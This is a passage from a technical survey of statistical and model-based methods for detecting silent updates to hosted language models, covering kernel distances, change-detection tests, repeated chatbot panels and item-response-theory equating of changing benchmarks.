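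The researchers preferred a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two replies have the same token. It is fast and works with few samples, but it can miss a reversal of meaning. Suppose the old snapshot says "take aspirin" half the time and "avoid alcohol" the other half, while the new one is split evenly between "take alcohol" and "avoid aspirin." Each word is as common in each position as it was before, so the Hamming MMD is exactly 0.

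Energy distance works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar texts get nearby lists. If $X$ and $X'$ are embeddings of two replies from the old snapshot and $Y$ and $Y'$ of two from the new one, the distance is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, chose it partly because it has no settings to tune. It still depends on the embedding model and cannot detect differences that the embeddings don't capture.

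*MAUVE* (Pillutla et al., 2021) also starts from embeddings. It was designed to compare machine-written text with human text, but a tester can replace the human text with the old snapshot's replies. The method groups all the embeddings into clusters and counts how often each snapshot's replies fall into each cluster. It then blends the two sets of frequencies in varying proportions and calculates how far each set diverges from each blend. Blending keeps the divergences finite. The divergences trace a curve, and the area under it is the score, which is 1 when the frequencies are identical and lower when they differ.

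*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) reports that the clusters respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface changes, so the score is good at detecting the former and poor at detecting the latter. According to *SOL* (2026), the score for one unchanged model varies with the number of samples and clusters, so March and June scores are comparable only if both numbers stay the same. With a common type of embedding, replacing the beginning of a text with random tokens hardly affects the score.

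Embedding-based comparisons can also miss changes at the end of an output. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) lists five popular embedding models that cut off text after 75 to 256 tokens. If an update removed the safety warning from the last paragraph of a 500-token answer, none of these models would detect the change. Weaker embedding models also gave the same text higher MAUVE scores, which made two collections look more alike than they were.

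### Testing whether a distance is more than noise

A permutation test shows how large a distance chance alone produces. The tester pools the replies to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance, then repeats this many times. If only 1% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is .01. This measures noise, as Kaplan's null test does, but requires no extra replies.

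Gao and colleagues tested how often such comparisons catch a real change. They had five open models continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, in five languages, for 50 tokens. They altered the models by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and by watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the choice of words. With an average of 10 samples per prompt from each version and a 5% false-alarm rate, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%, but it was much weaker against the mildest quantization.

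Llama-3 8B was also fine-tuned on computer code and tested on the same Wikipedia task. The test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps.

In the summer of 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the 31 endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The test could not show whether a company had compressed the model, altered its settings or made a mistake.

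### Cheaper tests for hosted models

Short answers make exact comparison possible again. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a few options, for example to pick a random number. Models pick some numbers more often than others, and which ones they pick most differs between models. With 250 requests across five questions, the test usually detected when a service had swapped one of 16 models for another. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models they priced. But changing the system prompt or the sampling settings could also trigger the test, even when the model was the same.

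Leshin and colleagues built a system that sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours, sums the energy distance over all prompts and accumulates the evidence with e-values, a close relative of the betting method. In tests on a model they hosted themselves, the system detected a new model family, a newer version, different server software and quantization on the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. On commercial services, it flagged one company's copy of the model Kimi K2 at nearly every check in November 2025 but never flagged the copy served by the model's developer. After each alarm, the system uses the newest sample as the baseline, which resets the measured drift.

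Black-Box Border Input Tracking, or B3IT, looks at a single token. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and if two tokens lead the field with scores that differ by $\Delta$, the higher one has probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A gap of .01 gives the leading token a probability of 50.25% at temperature 1 and 99.995% at temperature .001. So if two tokens tie at a very low temperature, a tiny change in the weights turns an even split into almost always the same answer. If one token leads clearly, the same change has no visible effect.

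In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call the tied cases border inputs. To find them, they send short random inputs three times each and keep those whose answers differ. They sample each border input 50 times as a reference. Later, they draw three new answers to each of five border inputs and measure the total variation between the new answers and the reference.

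On nine small open models with known alterations, B3IT ranked a changed model above an unchanged one 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, at an estimated cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The Hamming test scored 61% at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 88%.

Chauvin and colleagues then searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on 78% of them. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

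B3IT is meant to detect any change, however small. If used on Composer, it could correctly flag every five-hour release without showing whether the model had begun to avoid edits. It would be good for recording when a silent update happened, but a tester would need other questions to learn what the update did.

### What a large distance can mean

Distances show which models resemble each other. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, embedded many models' replies to the same prompts and found that models from the same family cluster together and that different families have moved closer over time. However, a distance doesn't show whether a difference matters to anyone.

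Gao and colleagues compared the Hamming distance between versions of a model with the gap in their accuracy on programming problems, where software can verify the answers. They found only a moderate link ($R^2 = .392$). Some pairs of versions were far apart even though both versions solved fewer than 10% of the problems. In one such pair, one version wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

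Differences in length and style can easily dominate a comparison of full outputs. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) mixed the outputs of two OpenAI models to make pairs of collections that differed by a known share of texts, then compared them on one feature at a time, such as sentiment, vocabulary or word count. With 11,000 texts in each collection, word count revealed a 3% difference in 97% of comparisons. Sentence embeddings revealed a 10% difference only half the time and never revealed a 5% difference. However, the study compressed each embedding to a single number, which probably discarded much of its information, so this result is weak evidence about full embeddings. Even with 22,000 texts, no feature revealed a 1% difference, and the rise in dangerous headache advice affects only 0.4% of replies.

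A large difference in reply length could hide a change in content. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared the open model Qwen-2.5-7B with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The copy's replies averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original, and harmful advice separated the two models on only 3.4% of test prompts. A general measure of the distance between their outputs would probably be large because of length alone, and almost as large without the harmful advice.

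One remedy is to choose a kernel that ignores style. If a judge labels each reply 1 for dangerous and 0 for safe, and the kernel multiplies the two labels, MMD becomes the squared difference between the two rates, or $(.005-.001)^2$ in the headache example. Length no longer matters, but the tester has to choose the behavior in advance and is again only comparing how often it occurs.

### Having a model describe the difference

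A language model can read the outputs of both snapshots and propose what has changed. Kempf and colleagues gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Another model listed the differences between the two replies to each prompt, software grouped similar differences, and a model summarized each group in a sentence such as "the new model uses more tables." A judge then checked each sentence on 500 new prompts, deciding which model's reply showed the behavior more strongly or whether neither showed it.

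They report two numbers for each sentence. Frequency is the share of prompts where the judge detected the behavior, and accuracy is the share of those prompts where the behavior appeared in the predicted model. Combining them into one score would lose information. For example, a behavior detected on 3.4% of prompts and always in the predicted model has the same net difference, 3.4 points, as one detected on every prompt but in the predicted model only 51.7% of the time. The harmful financial advice was detected on 17 prompts (3.4%), each time in the predicted model, so its accuracy was 100%. Random guessing would get all 17 right about once in 131,000 attempts.

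The method found undocumented changes in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. To check, the researchers searched the text and found tables in 13.9% of the preview version's replies, up from 0.7% in the stable version. The preview version also used more mathematical notation.

They also tried a method built on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into many separate features. It passes both collections through one reader model and looks for features that are active more often in one of them. This method was about as accurate as the language model, but its descriptions were more literal. For example, it reported more pipe and hyphen characters where the language model reported tables.

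Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, add stricter statistics. They group prompts by topic. For each group, a model reads about 20 pairs of replies and writes one statement of how they differ. A second model then scores how well each of a set of new replies fits the statement, without being told their source. A statement passes if the scores separate the two models being compared, under a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

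To check the method, they gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personalities. The pipeline identified the personality in every run, even when the prompts were about other subjects. This was an easy case because such an instruction affects most replies. They then examined three real changes to small Llama models. The table shows how many statements passed, averaged over three runs and rounded.

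| Change to the model | Personality prompts (135 statements) | Prompts about people and groups (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts in the weights | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The edited model began talking about Albania and the Soviet Union, probably because some of the edits concerned places there. It also endorsed dominance and deception more often. A standard yes-or-no personality test had shown almost no change. The model that had unlearned Harry Potter also gave vaguer and less accurate answers about other people, but the personality prompts revealed no differences.

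A statement passes if it helps tell the models apart, even if parts of it are false. Pope and colleagues note that the statements often combine several differences in tone and content. A tester should measure each claim in a worrying statement directly, with a separate probe.

These methods are also weak at detecting rare behavior. If 0.5% of the new snapshot's replies contain dangerous advice, the model that writes the statements will see an example in a set of 20 replies less than 10% of the time. With Kempf's 500 test prompts, the judge would see about three cases on average from the two snapshots combined. Pope and colleagues put the cost at about $0.09 per statement, or $18 for all 200, which would be around $2,600 a month at Composer's pace. They recommend the method for occasional audits rather than continuous monitoring.

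A tester who compares only two snapshots may also mistake an old quirk for a new one. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes prompts for finding traits that one model has and several others lack. Comparing a new snapshot with five earlier ones in this way would filter out quirks that had appeared in an earlier snapshot and then disappeared.

Some changes do not appear in a model's text. Kempf and colleagues tested a version of Google's Gemma trained to assume that its user was a woman, and neither method detected the assumption because the model never expressed it in response to their prompts. *Diff Mining* (2026) proposes comparing the scores that two models give to every possible next token, which can reveal the purpose of fine-tuning even on unrelated text. Many companies do not provide access to these scores.

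Developers can also compare the models' internal features directly, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns of false positives. Fine-tuning can change how a model represents a feature it already had, so that the feature looks new. A tester who finds an apparently new feature still has to show that the model behaves differently.

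## Asking a hosted model the same questions over months

A statistical test can reveal within hours that a hosted model has changed, but people who rely on a chatbot's judgment also need to know whether that judgment has shifted and whether the shift lasts. Survey researchers study such changes in people with a panel, asking the same respondents the same questions at regular intervals. A tester can use this method on a model by sending it a fixed set of questions on a schedule, several times on each date. Differences between dates combine noise and drift, so the tester uses differences between answers from the same date to measure the noise.

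### Subtracting the noise

A tester can miss drift by checking only whether new answers differ from old ones by more than the old ones differ from each other. Suppose that in March a model rates a policy +2 half the time and +3 the other half, so two March answers differ by 0.5 points on average. By June the model gives +2 only 20% of the time and +3 the other 80%, which raises its average rating from 2.5 to 2.8. A March answer and a June answer also differ by 0.5 points on average (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), so the comparison shows no drift.

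The figures match because the model also became more consistent. Two June answers differ by only 0.32 points on average. Energy distance detects the shift because it subtracts the noise within each date. Half the energy distance, computed on scores instead of embeddings, is .50 − (.50 + .32)/2 = .09. Here that equals the square of the 0.3-point shift, so a small value can reflect a sizeable change.

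It is also better to spread the runs over many days than to do them all at once. If a model's average score varies from day to day with standard deviation $\tau$, and from run to run within a day with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the standard error over $d$ days with $r$ runs each is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{d} + \frac{\sigma^2}{d\,r}}$$

With $\tau = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, thirty runs on one day give a standard error of 0.21, while two runs on each of fifteen days give 0.08. The formula assumes that the daily variations are independent. If they last for several days, spreading the runs across days helps less.

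### Five chatbots, twice a day for a month

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports a panel run from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The panel covered Mistral's Vibe, Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, all through the ordinary chat interfaces. Each chatbot scored 40 actions by US presidents since 2009 for their effect on the country over 50 years, on a scale from −5 to +5, and 15 hypothetical reforms on a scale from 1 to 5. It also gave its confidence and a short reason for each score.

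Every day, Vasilyev gave each chatbot both lists twice, in fresh temporary chats, with the second run right after the first. This produced 16,500 judgments. The items were shuffled daily but kept the same order in both of that day's runs. The table shows the average differences for the presidential actions.

| Comparison | Most chatbots | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27–0.39 | Mistral, 0.55 |
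| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46–0.62 | Mistral, about 1.0 |
| Two different chatbots, same day | 0.67–0.88 | The two Opus settings, 0.38 |

For most of the chatbots, waiting a month changed a judgment less than switching to another company's product.

Much of the increase in the difference between answers came on the first day. Answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than answers from the same day, and the next 24 days added only another 0.06 to 0.14, except for Mistral. One day of news is unlikely to change a verdict on the Affordable Care Act of 2010, so Vasilyev thinks the new order of the items most likely caused the jump. A tester who treated the same-day difference as all of the noise would have concluded that all five configurations drifted overnight.

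The design cannot fully separate the effect of the new order from the effect of a day passing, as Vasilyev acknowledges. Two runs in quick succession may also reach the same server more often than runs a day apart, and Kaplan found that moving one unchanged model to a different server could shift its score by almost three points out of 100. Two extra runs would help separate these causes. A run in a new order straight after the first would show the effect of order, and a run in the old order some hours later would show the effect of time and servers.

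### Three changes in the services

The panel also caught three changes in the services themselves.

| Chatbot and period | Measure | During the change | Comparison days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, 18–21 and 23–24 September | Length of comments | 82.5 characters | 71.0 |
| | Average reform score | 3.41 | 3.67 |
| Mistral, from 27 September | Length of comments on actions | 89.5 characters | 30.8 |
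| | Confidence in action scores | 2.92 | 4.05 |
| Opus 5 (high effort), five days from 15 to 21 September | Share of actions scored 0 | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| | Average size of action scores, ignoring sign | 2.04 | 2.81 |

Vasilyev asked the Claude models each day for their knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data end. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August 2026, wrote longer comments, and rated the reforms as less important and less contested. On 22 September, in the middle of this period, its answer, comments and ratings all returned to normal. Vasilyev classified days as altered by the stated cutoff, so they could not have been picked to fit the scores. A model's claims about itself are unreliable, but this pattern suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

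The Mistral change was permanent. Mistral had moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its product. The main visible signs were that "incognito mode" became "Temporary chat" and a separate Think option disappeared the next day. Mistral announced the migration in its release notes, but it moved accounts in phases.

This single switch made Mistral's drift look gradual. Only 1 of the 29 pairs of consecutive days straddles the switch, compared with 10 of the 20 pairs ten days apart and every pair at least sixteen days apart. The average difference therefore kept rising with the gap between days. The new system was also more consistent, with same-day differences of 0.46 points instead of 0.66, so the noise measured before the switch is higher than the noise after it.

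Opus 5 became more neutral on five days. It gave more zeros, its confidence fell by about half a point, and its comments contained words such as "uncertain" about twice as often. The results changed together at both effort settings, so the cause was probably something the settings shared. The length of the comments and the stated knowledge cutoff did not change. A plain average of the 40 scores would also have been a poor guide, because positive and negative scores cancel and keep it near zero. Vasilyev found the change by tracking the absolute values of the scores.

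The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Because Vasilyev had identified the five days from the data, he tested a different split, comparing all days before the release with those from it onward. Even with four ordinary days in the first group, 11 of 12 measures differed significantly at the 5% level. The release date comes from outside the data, though Vasilyev might not have chosen it if the episode had not ended then. Sonnet 5 also reported the later cutoff on three of the five days (18, 19 and 21 September). This may be a coincidence, or the two changes may have had a common cause at Anthropic.

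### A pinned model in June and August

Programmers who use an API can often request a model by a fixed identifier, which is meant to keep them on one snapshot. Anthropic says in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier. It also says that the software around the model, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change and may cause minor differences.

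*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) studies how the form of a question affects models' answers to 20 moral dilemmas. It also compares Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers in June 2026 with its answers about seven weeks later, in August.

One measure, the yes-no contrast, compares answers to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" If a model answers yes to the first question 40% of the time and no to the second 67% of the time, the contrast is .40 − .67 = −.27. Both answers support the same course of action, so the difference shows a bias toward the word "no." Another measure, the order effect, is how much the answer depends on which option is listed first. The August test repeated the June questions through the same client program.

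| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-no contrast, reasoning off | −.273 | −.273 |
| Order effect, reasoning off | −.176 | −.091 |
| Share of runs with reasoning, low effort | 59% | 0% |

The order effect roughly halved while the yes-no contrast stayed the same, so someone who tracked only the contrast would have concluded that the model had not changed. The contrast matched to three decimal places partly by luck, since the model's answers vary from run to run. The estimate that the order effect halved comes from 11 matched groups of questions. In two larger comparisons, the effect fell by 41% to 48%, so it is fairly certain that it fell but less certain by how much.

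The model's use of reasoning changed even more. At low effort, it reasoned in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. It could still reason, and did so every time at maximum effort in August, though it wrote only about 80% as much as in June. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary medicine. Huang found no notice of these changes and could not identify which part of the service had caused them.

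To see how much an unchanged model might vary, Huang also sent three other models the same prompts on two occasions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time after 3 to 14 days, but its average position on the dilemmas moved by only .001 on a scale from −1 to +1. Individual answers can change often while the average barely changes.

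Keeping the same client program matters because these programs add their own text to the prompt. By default, Anthropic's command-line client put a 17,766-character system prompt before Huang's question. If a tester uses the client in June and the plain API in August, any difference in the answers could come from the date or the added text. In one such comparison on Sonnet 4.6, most of the apparent effect of the client was due to the passage of time. Huang recommends asking some of the old questions again before combining data from different dates, and reporting how much the answers have changed.

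### Political answers over longer periods

In the largest of these panels, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and combined each with 22 prompt variations, such as "I am a Democrat" or a request to explain the reasoning, for a total of 12,606 prompts. They measured change by comparing embeddings of the replies from different dates.

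The researchers found both gradual drifts and abrupt shifts. Some shifts coincided with announced updates, and others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across many questions. The researchers could not trace particular shifts to particular causes, but they suggest that developers may have adjusted their safeguards after debates or scandals.

Cen and colleagues separated questions whose answers should stay the same throughout a campaign, such as the minimum age for a president, from questions whose answers may depend on events, such as a candidate's chances. If a model's answers to the first kind change, the likely cause is a change in the model or its service. The researchers also gave some models web search and left others offline. An offline model cannot read the news, so a change in its answers about a candidate's chances also points to an update.

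Vasilyev describes *Changing Tunes*, a 2026 study by Nogueira and colleagues that asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions every week for 36 weeks. The models' political answers drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new model, and the models hedged more over time.

Hedging alone can produce this kind of drift. Most studies find that language models lean left of center. Suppose a model scores −0.4 on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right) whenever it takes a position. If it starts giving neutral answers to a quarter of the questions, its average rises to −0.3, even though its other answers haven't changed. A tester can tell hedging from a change of opinion by reporting the share of neutral answers separately from the average of the rest.

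### What an outsider cannot tell apart

A panel can show when a service's answers changed but seldom why, because new weights, a new system prompt, different routing and different web search results can all look the same from outside. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 has only one version, dated 24 July 2026, so a change to that prompt is unlikely, but the other causes remain possible. Questioning several chatbots on the same days helps distinguish news events from service changes, because a news event should affect most of them, while a service change usually affects one company's products. This evidence is only suggestive, since an event can also lead one company to tighten its safeguards.

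Fixed questions also become outdated. Vasilyev's list ends in January 2026, more than half a year before the panel began, so that most of the actions would be in the models' training data. But the prompt asks the models to consider consequences that became apparent later, so a model's score for the 2025 tariffs could reasonably change as economic data arrive. This would look like drift even if the model applied the same standards to the new evidence. Replacing outdated questions would make the scores hard to compare, as with the editions of CursorBench.

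Publishing the questions lets other researchers repeat a panel, but the questions can then enter the training data of later models. Cen and colleagues released their questions with the models' answers, as did Vasilyev. A later model trained on these files could repeat its predecessors' answers and seem more stable than it is. Nineteen of Huang's 20 dilemmas come word for word from earlier publications, and Huang considers it plausible that the models had already seen them.

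A tester can keep some questions private and compare results on them with results on the published ones. If a new snapshot's scores differ from the old one's by 0.1 points on the published questions but by 0.4 on comparable private ones, the published set may have become a poor measure of drift. Private questions are not entirely safe either, because the company running the model receives them every time the tester asks them.

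## Keeping scores comparable when the test questions change

Testers eventually have to replace even private questions. Some leak into training data, some become so easy that every new model passes them, and some go out of date, like Vasilyev's item on the 2025 tariffs. *LLMEval-Fair* (2026), a 30-month study of nearly 60 models, reports a performance ceiling on memorized knowledge and contamination that fixed benchmarks could not detect.

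However, new questions make scores hard to compare over time. As with the editions of CursorBench, a lower score on a new set may only mean that its questions are harder. Exam boards have the same problem whenever they write a new exam, and they solve it by equating, which puts scores from different sets of questions on one scale.

### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models, developed for human exams, that separates the difficulty of the questions from the ability of whoever answers them. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the chance of a correct answer as

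$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test taker's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, whose unit is the logit. A language model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance on a question one logit easier, and a 27% chance on a question one logit harder.

A language model with an ability of 1 has an 88%, 73% and 50% chance of correctly answering March questions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, so its expected score is 70%. On June questions with difficulties of 0, 1 and 2, its expected score falls to 50% solely because the questions are harder.

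Some questions also separate strong models from weak ones better than others. The two-parameter model multiplies the gap by a discrimination parameter $a$, which gives $P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as above. A model whose ability is one logit above a question's difficulty passes 88% of the time if $a$ is 2 but only 62% of the time if $a$ is 0.5.

To estimate these numbers, a tester gives the questions to many reference models and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit their right and wrong answers. But the answers determine only the gaps between abilities and difficulties. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the tester has to choose a zero point for each calibration, such as the average difficulty of the questions in that set.

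Two separate calibrations therefore have different zeros. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analyzed the first and second versions of Hugging Face's leaderboard, a popular ranking of open models, as separate studies. Within each version, his estimates improve on the plain average, which counts hard and easy questions the same. But comparing a model's ability in one version with another model's ability in the other requires a link between the two scales.

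### Linking through shared questions

The usual link is a group of anchors, the questions that appear unchanged in both sets. If an anchor still works the same way, a model's chance of passing it cannot depend on which scale the tester uses. The gap between ability and difficulty must then be equal on both:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} - b_{\text{old}} = \theta_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{new}} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \theta_{\text{old}} = \theta_{\text{new}} - (b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}})$$

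Each anchor gives its own estimate of the shift $b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}}$, and the tester averages them.

| Anchor | Difficulty, old scale | Difficulty, new scale | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

An ability of 1.5 on the new scale is therefore 1.1 on the old one. If zero on each scale is the average difficulty of that month's questions, the anchors look 0.4 harder in June because the June questions are 0.4 easier on average. Suppose the March snapshot had an ability of 1.3. Without the link, the June snapshot seems to have gained 0.2, but it actually lost 0.2.

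In the two-parameter model, the unit of the scale is arbitrary as well as the zero, so the conversion becomes $\theta_{\text{old}} = A\,\theta_{\text{new}} + B$. Mean-sigma linking finds $A$ and $B$ by matching the mean and the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties:

$$A = \frac{\text{SD}(b_{\text{old}})}{\text{SD}(b_{\text{new}})}, \qquad B = \text{mean}(b_{\text{old}}) - A\cdot\text{mean}(b_{\text{new}})$$

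If the anchors' new difficulties were −0.85, 0.4 and 1.65, they would be 1.25 times as spread out as before, so $A$ would be 0.8 and $B$ would be −0.32. An ability of 1.5 would then convert to 0.88.

Mean-sigma linking uses only the anchor questions' difficulties, and difficulty estimates can be unreliable for very hard or poorly discriminating questions. For a question with a discrimination of 0.3, raising the difficulty from 4 to 5 lowers the chance that a model of ability 0 passes from 23% to 18%. That change makes little practical difference, but if the question is one of three anchors, it would move their average difficulty by a third of a logit.

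Stocking-Lord linking avoids this by comparing expected scores. It chooses the $A$ and $B$ that bring the total expected score on the anchors as close as possible under the two calibrations, across a range of abilities $\theta_q$:

$$\min_{A,B}\;\sum_q\Big[\sum_j P(\theta_q;\,a_j^{\text{old}},b_j^{\text{old}}) - \sum_j P\big(\theta_q;\,a_j^{\text{new}}/A,\;A\,b_j^{\text{new}}+B\big)\Big]^2$$

Stocking-Lord linking compares totals across the anchor questions, so one that has become easier can cancel out one that has become harder. Haebara linking, a similar method, compares the anchor questions one at a time and adds up the squared differences, so they cannot cancel out.

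Every linking method produces an estimate, and the error in that estimate pushes all later comparisons in the same direction. If the shifts of twenty anchors vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their average is about 0.07. Giving the new snapshot more questions does not reduce this error. If the question set changes every month and the errors are independent, a chain of twelve such links would have a standard error of about 0.23.

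### Linking through frozen models

Common-person linking uses the same test takers while all the questions change. Suppose three old models have estimated abilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6 on the March questions and 0.6, 1.3 and 2.0 on the June questions. If the models have not changed, the scale must have shifted by 0.4.

Exam boards can seldom rely on this, because people learn between tests and get tired when they sit two long exams in a row. A model whose weights are stored on the tester's own disk has neither problem. A hosted model can change while its identifier stays the same, as Huang found, so the reference models should be ones the tester can run herself.

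A developer that still has the March snapshot can rerun it on the June questions, so it doesn't need to link the two tests to a common scale. Linking matters when researchers can no longer run the old snapshot and have only its recorded answers, which is usually the case outside the company.

Epoch AI, a research group, applies the same principle to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 of them, using models tested on more than one to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium) at 150, and its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep those values as benchmarks are added. Two benchmarks can have few models in common. For a chart of how benchmarks correlate, Epoch AI kept only a subset in which every pair shared at least five models.

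Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used more than 3,000 models as the link. Fitting a single IRT model to every question would have taken too much computing, so they split the questions into groups of at least 100, calibrated each group separately and joined the scales by mean-sigma linking. Their adaptive test, ATLAS, gives each model the questions that are most informative at its current estimated ability. In the two-parameter IRT model, an answer's information is $a^2P(1-P)$, which is highest when the model being tested has an even chance of passing. Using 41 of 5,600 questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ATLAS estimated abilities to within 0.157 logits, on average, of the estimates from all 5,600.

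Forty questions with a discrimination of 1.5 and a 50% chance of passing give a standard error of $1/\sqrt{40 \times 1.5^2 \times 0.25}$, or 0.21. That is precise enough to rank models whose abilities run from about −3 to 3, but coarse for detecting drift. The standard error of the difference between two snapshots is 0.30, so the minimum detectable change is about 0.83 logits. A model would have to go from passing 50% of such questions to passing 78% before the test would probably detect the change.

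### When newer models have seen the anchors

Anchor questions are the most likely to leak because testers reuse them. Suppose the reference models in the June calibration have memorized the third anchor in the table above. They pass it more often than their ability would predict, so its estimated difficulty on the new scale is −0.1 instead of 1.4. The three shifts are now 0.4, 0.4 and −1.1, which average −0.1, so an ability of 1.5 converts to 1.6 instead of 1.1. The June snapshot appears to have gained 0.3 since March, when it has actually lost 0.2. The bad link makes the fresh questions, which have not leaked, look half a logit harder than they are, and this inflates the June result.

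In this case, the leaked anchor is easy to spot because it disagrees with the others. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that two groups of equal ability have different chances of passing the same question. Researchers have mostly tested AI benchmarks for DIF by comparing languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varies least across languages. It aligns each language's scale with English using these anchors, then tests whether each remaining question still differs in difficulty, correcting for the number of tests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) keeps the 40 prompts that behave most consistently. A tester could look for leaks by running the same comparison between older and newer models instead of between languages.

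Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), who work on the Duolingo English Test, describe a simpler screen in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*. They fit a provisional mean-sigma link, drop the 10% of anchors farthest from it, and refit, for up to five rounds. This can remove up to 41% of the anchors, so the method needs many of them to start with.

None of these screens works if all the anchors have leaked equally. If the June models had memorized all three anchors well enough to make each look 0.5 easier, the shifts would agree perfectly at −0.1, and the ability would again convert to 1.6. The anchors alone cannot distinguish this from a real difference between the question sets. Scores from frozen models can show which it is, provided the models' training ended before either set existed, since they could not have memorized the questions.

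Screening anchors can hide drift. Suppose an update makes a model refuse chemistry questions but changes nothing else. The chemistry anchors would stop matching the rest, the screen would drop them as faulty, and the link would rest only on anchors the update had not affected. Before dropping an anchor, the tester should read it and find out whether the new models have seen it or have changed their behavior on its subject.

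The choice of questions matters most when score differences are small, as they usually are between successive snapshots. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on the half of each benchmark where a model's family, such as Qwen or Llama, made the least difference to performance among models of equal ability. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% on random halves of the same composition. On those four benchmarks, near-tied models from the same family also swapped places about ten percentage points more often than chance would explain.

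### Banks of questions that keep growing

A test in constant use needs a question bank that its makers can add to without disturbing earlier results. In the largest experiment here, which used data from human test takers, Jewsbury and colleagues took four consecutive quarters of the Duolingo test, each with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test takers. They calibrated each quarter separately, linked the quarters with a version of Haebara's method that gives less weight to anchors with inconsistent results, and combined the results. The question difficulties correlated at .998 with those from a single analysis of all the data, which would have needed far more computing at every update. They also computed the link 200 times, using different plausible difficulties, so that the final estimates reflected uncertainty about the link.

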